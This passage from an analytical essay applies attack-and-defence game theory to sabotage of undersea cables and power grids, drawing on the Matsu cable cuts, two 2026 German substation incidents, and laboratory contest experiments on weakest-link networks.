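All the main games assume that the operator knows it is under attack, which is often the hardest thing to establish with cables. Tong (2026) reviews the record in *Submarine cable cuts around Taiwan*. In February 2023, both main cables between Taiwan's main island and its Matsu islands failed. Taiwanese authorities linked the failures to Chinese vessels, but the public evidence did not show that Beijing had ordered the damage. In a later case, a court sentenced the captain of the ship *Hong Tai 58* to three years in prison. Prosecutors decided not to charge the captain of another ship, the *Hai Hong Gong 66*.

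European cases have been just as difficult. Finnish authorities suspected a tanker, the *Eagle S*, of damaging cables in the Baltic Sea in December 2024. A court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, but an appeals court has since revived it. The evidence of preparation for attacks is better. Nikolich and Gallo report that in spring 2026 Britain, Norway and the United States tracked and disrupted a covert Russian exercise off Norway that simulated an attack.

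Accidents are so common that each case is hard to judge. Suppose one fault in twenty is deliberate, and that a ship behaves suspiciously nearby in 80 percent of deliberate cases and 10 percent of accidents. A suspicious ship then raises the chance of sabotage from 5 percent to only about 30 percent. A threat to punish the attacker is weak when sabotage is this uncertain. Spare cables and fast repair help whatever the cause, and Tong notes that even a successful prosecution can't restore a connection.

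Matsu also shows that a connectivity score can miss degraded service. Microwave links kept the islands connected after both cables failed, so the operator would have lost nothing in a game that scores only whether the network stays connected. But residents struggled to book medical appointments, businesses lost access to online orders, and some people bought Chinese SIM cards to get a usable signal near the coast.

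### Two incidents in Germany

On 1 September 2026, two incidents within a day disrupted the German grid, one in the east and one in the west. The police treated the western one as deliberate, according to ABC News' *German authorities probe suspected sabotage after 2 power substation disruptions* (2026). The western incident took five coal-fired units with a combined capacity of 4,200 megawatts offline. Neither incident caused a general power outage.

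The Insider's *Germany investigates second suspected electricity grid sabotage case* (2026) reports that the owner expected 2,600 megawatts back the next day and the other 1,600 over the weekend. On that schedule, the grid lost about nine gigawatt-days of generating capacity. A performance curve for generation would therefore drop sharply, while one for supply to consumers would stay flat.

European operators plan to the N−1 standard, which covers only one loss at a time. The loss of five units at once exceeded that standard, but the reserves were still enough. Herbert Saurugg, a blackout expert, told The Insider that the outcome also depends on the load and reserves at the time, and on luck. Spare capacity also protects some areas less than others. An arson attack in Berlin in January caused a large outage, probably because local networks have fewer alternative routes than the national one.

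Saurugg also asks whether an attack is worth the effort if its impact stays manageable, which is how Chen and colleagues model deterrence. But attacks still happened, and Christian Rehtanz, an energy researcher in Dortmund, calls them pinpricks meant to show that attacks are possible. If he is right, the attacker's payoff was attention rather than lost service, and no amount of spare capacity would remove it. Investigators in the west were considering two explanations, sabotage ordered by a foreign state and left-wing extremism. An operator that doesn't know who attacked can't know the attacker's payoffs.

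### If AI makes attacks cheaper

If AI tools made attacks cheaper, operators might have to change their designs. In the ten-drone example, with a repair time of 0.2 and a price of 1/8 per cut, the operator builds a ring and keeps 0.50. If the price per cut halves, the attacker will pay for three cuts, deterrence becomes too expensive, and the operator does best to accept an outage and keep 0.30. Repairing twice as fast would make the ring sufficient again, but the operator would have to pay for the speed.

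### People playing attack and defence

Researchers can set every cost and payoff in a laboratory and compare people's choices with the equilibrium. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2019) did this in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*. One participant attacks a set of targets and another defends them. The attacker needs to win only one target, while the defender has to hold them all, as an operator has to hold every link of a tree. Both decide at the same time how much to spend on each target.

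Kovenock and colleagues compared two rules for deciding who wins a target. Under the auction rule, the side that spends more on a target wins it. The attacker needs only one success, so in equilibrium it picks a single target at random and spends a random amount on it, a strategy the researchers call guerrilla warfare. The defender has to spend something on every target. Participants playing the attacker chose a single target more than 80 percent of the time, close to the prediction.

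Under the lottery rule, each side's chance of winning a target equals its share of the total spending there. The first units spent on a target raise that chance the most, so the attacker should spread its spending evenly over all targets. Participants still attacked a single target almost 45 percent of the time.

An example with two targets shows how much the attacker loses by making this mistake. Suppose a successful attack is worth 27 to the attacker, and holding both targets is worth 54 to the defender. In equilibrium, the attacker spends 4 on each target and the defender spends 8 on each. The defender holds each target with probability 2/3 and both with probability 4/9, so the attacker nets 27 × 5/9 − 8 = 7. If the attacker instead puts all 8 units on one target, it wins half the time and nets 5.5, while the defender's payoff rises from 8 to 11. The attacker loses only about a fifth of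 its gain, which might explain why people keep making the mistake.

People also tend to overspend in contests. In *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, Sheremeta (2013) reviewed experiments in which participants pay for a chance to win a prize, and found median spending 72 percent above the equilibrium. One explanation is that people enjoy winning for its own sake, since some pay even when the prize is worth nothing. An operator that expects rational attackers to stay away when an attack isn't worthwhile may therefore see more attacks than the equilibrium predicts.

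These departures don't appear in every experiment. The network-building experiment by Goyal and colleagues ended close to an equilibrium. Its participants, however, could see the network and adjust their links as it grew, while those in the weakest-link game had to guess an opponent's simultaneous move. Neither experiment let anyone repair a damaged link, so neither tests whether the prospect of a quick repair deters human attackers.
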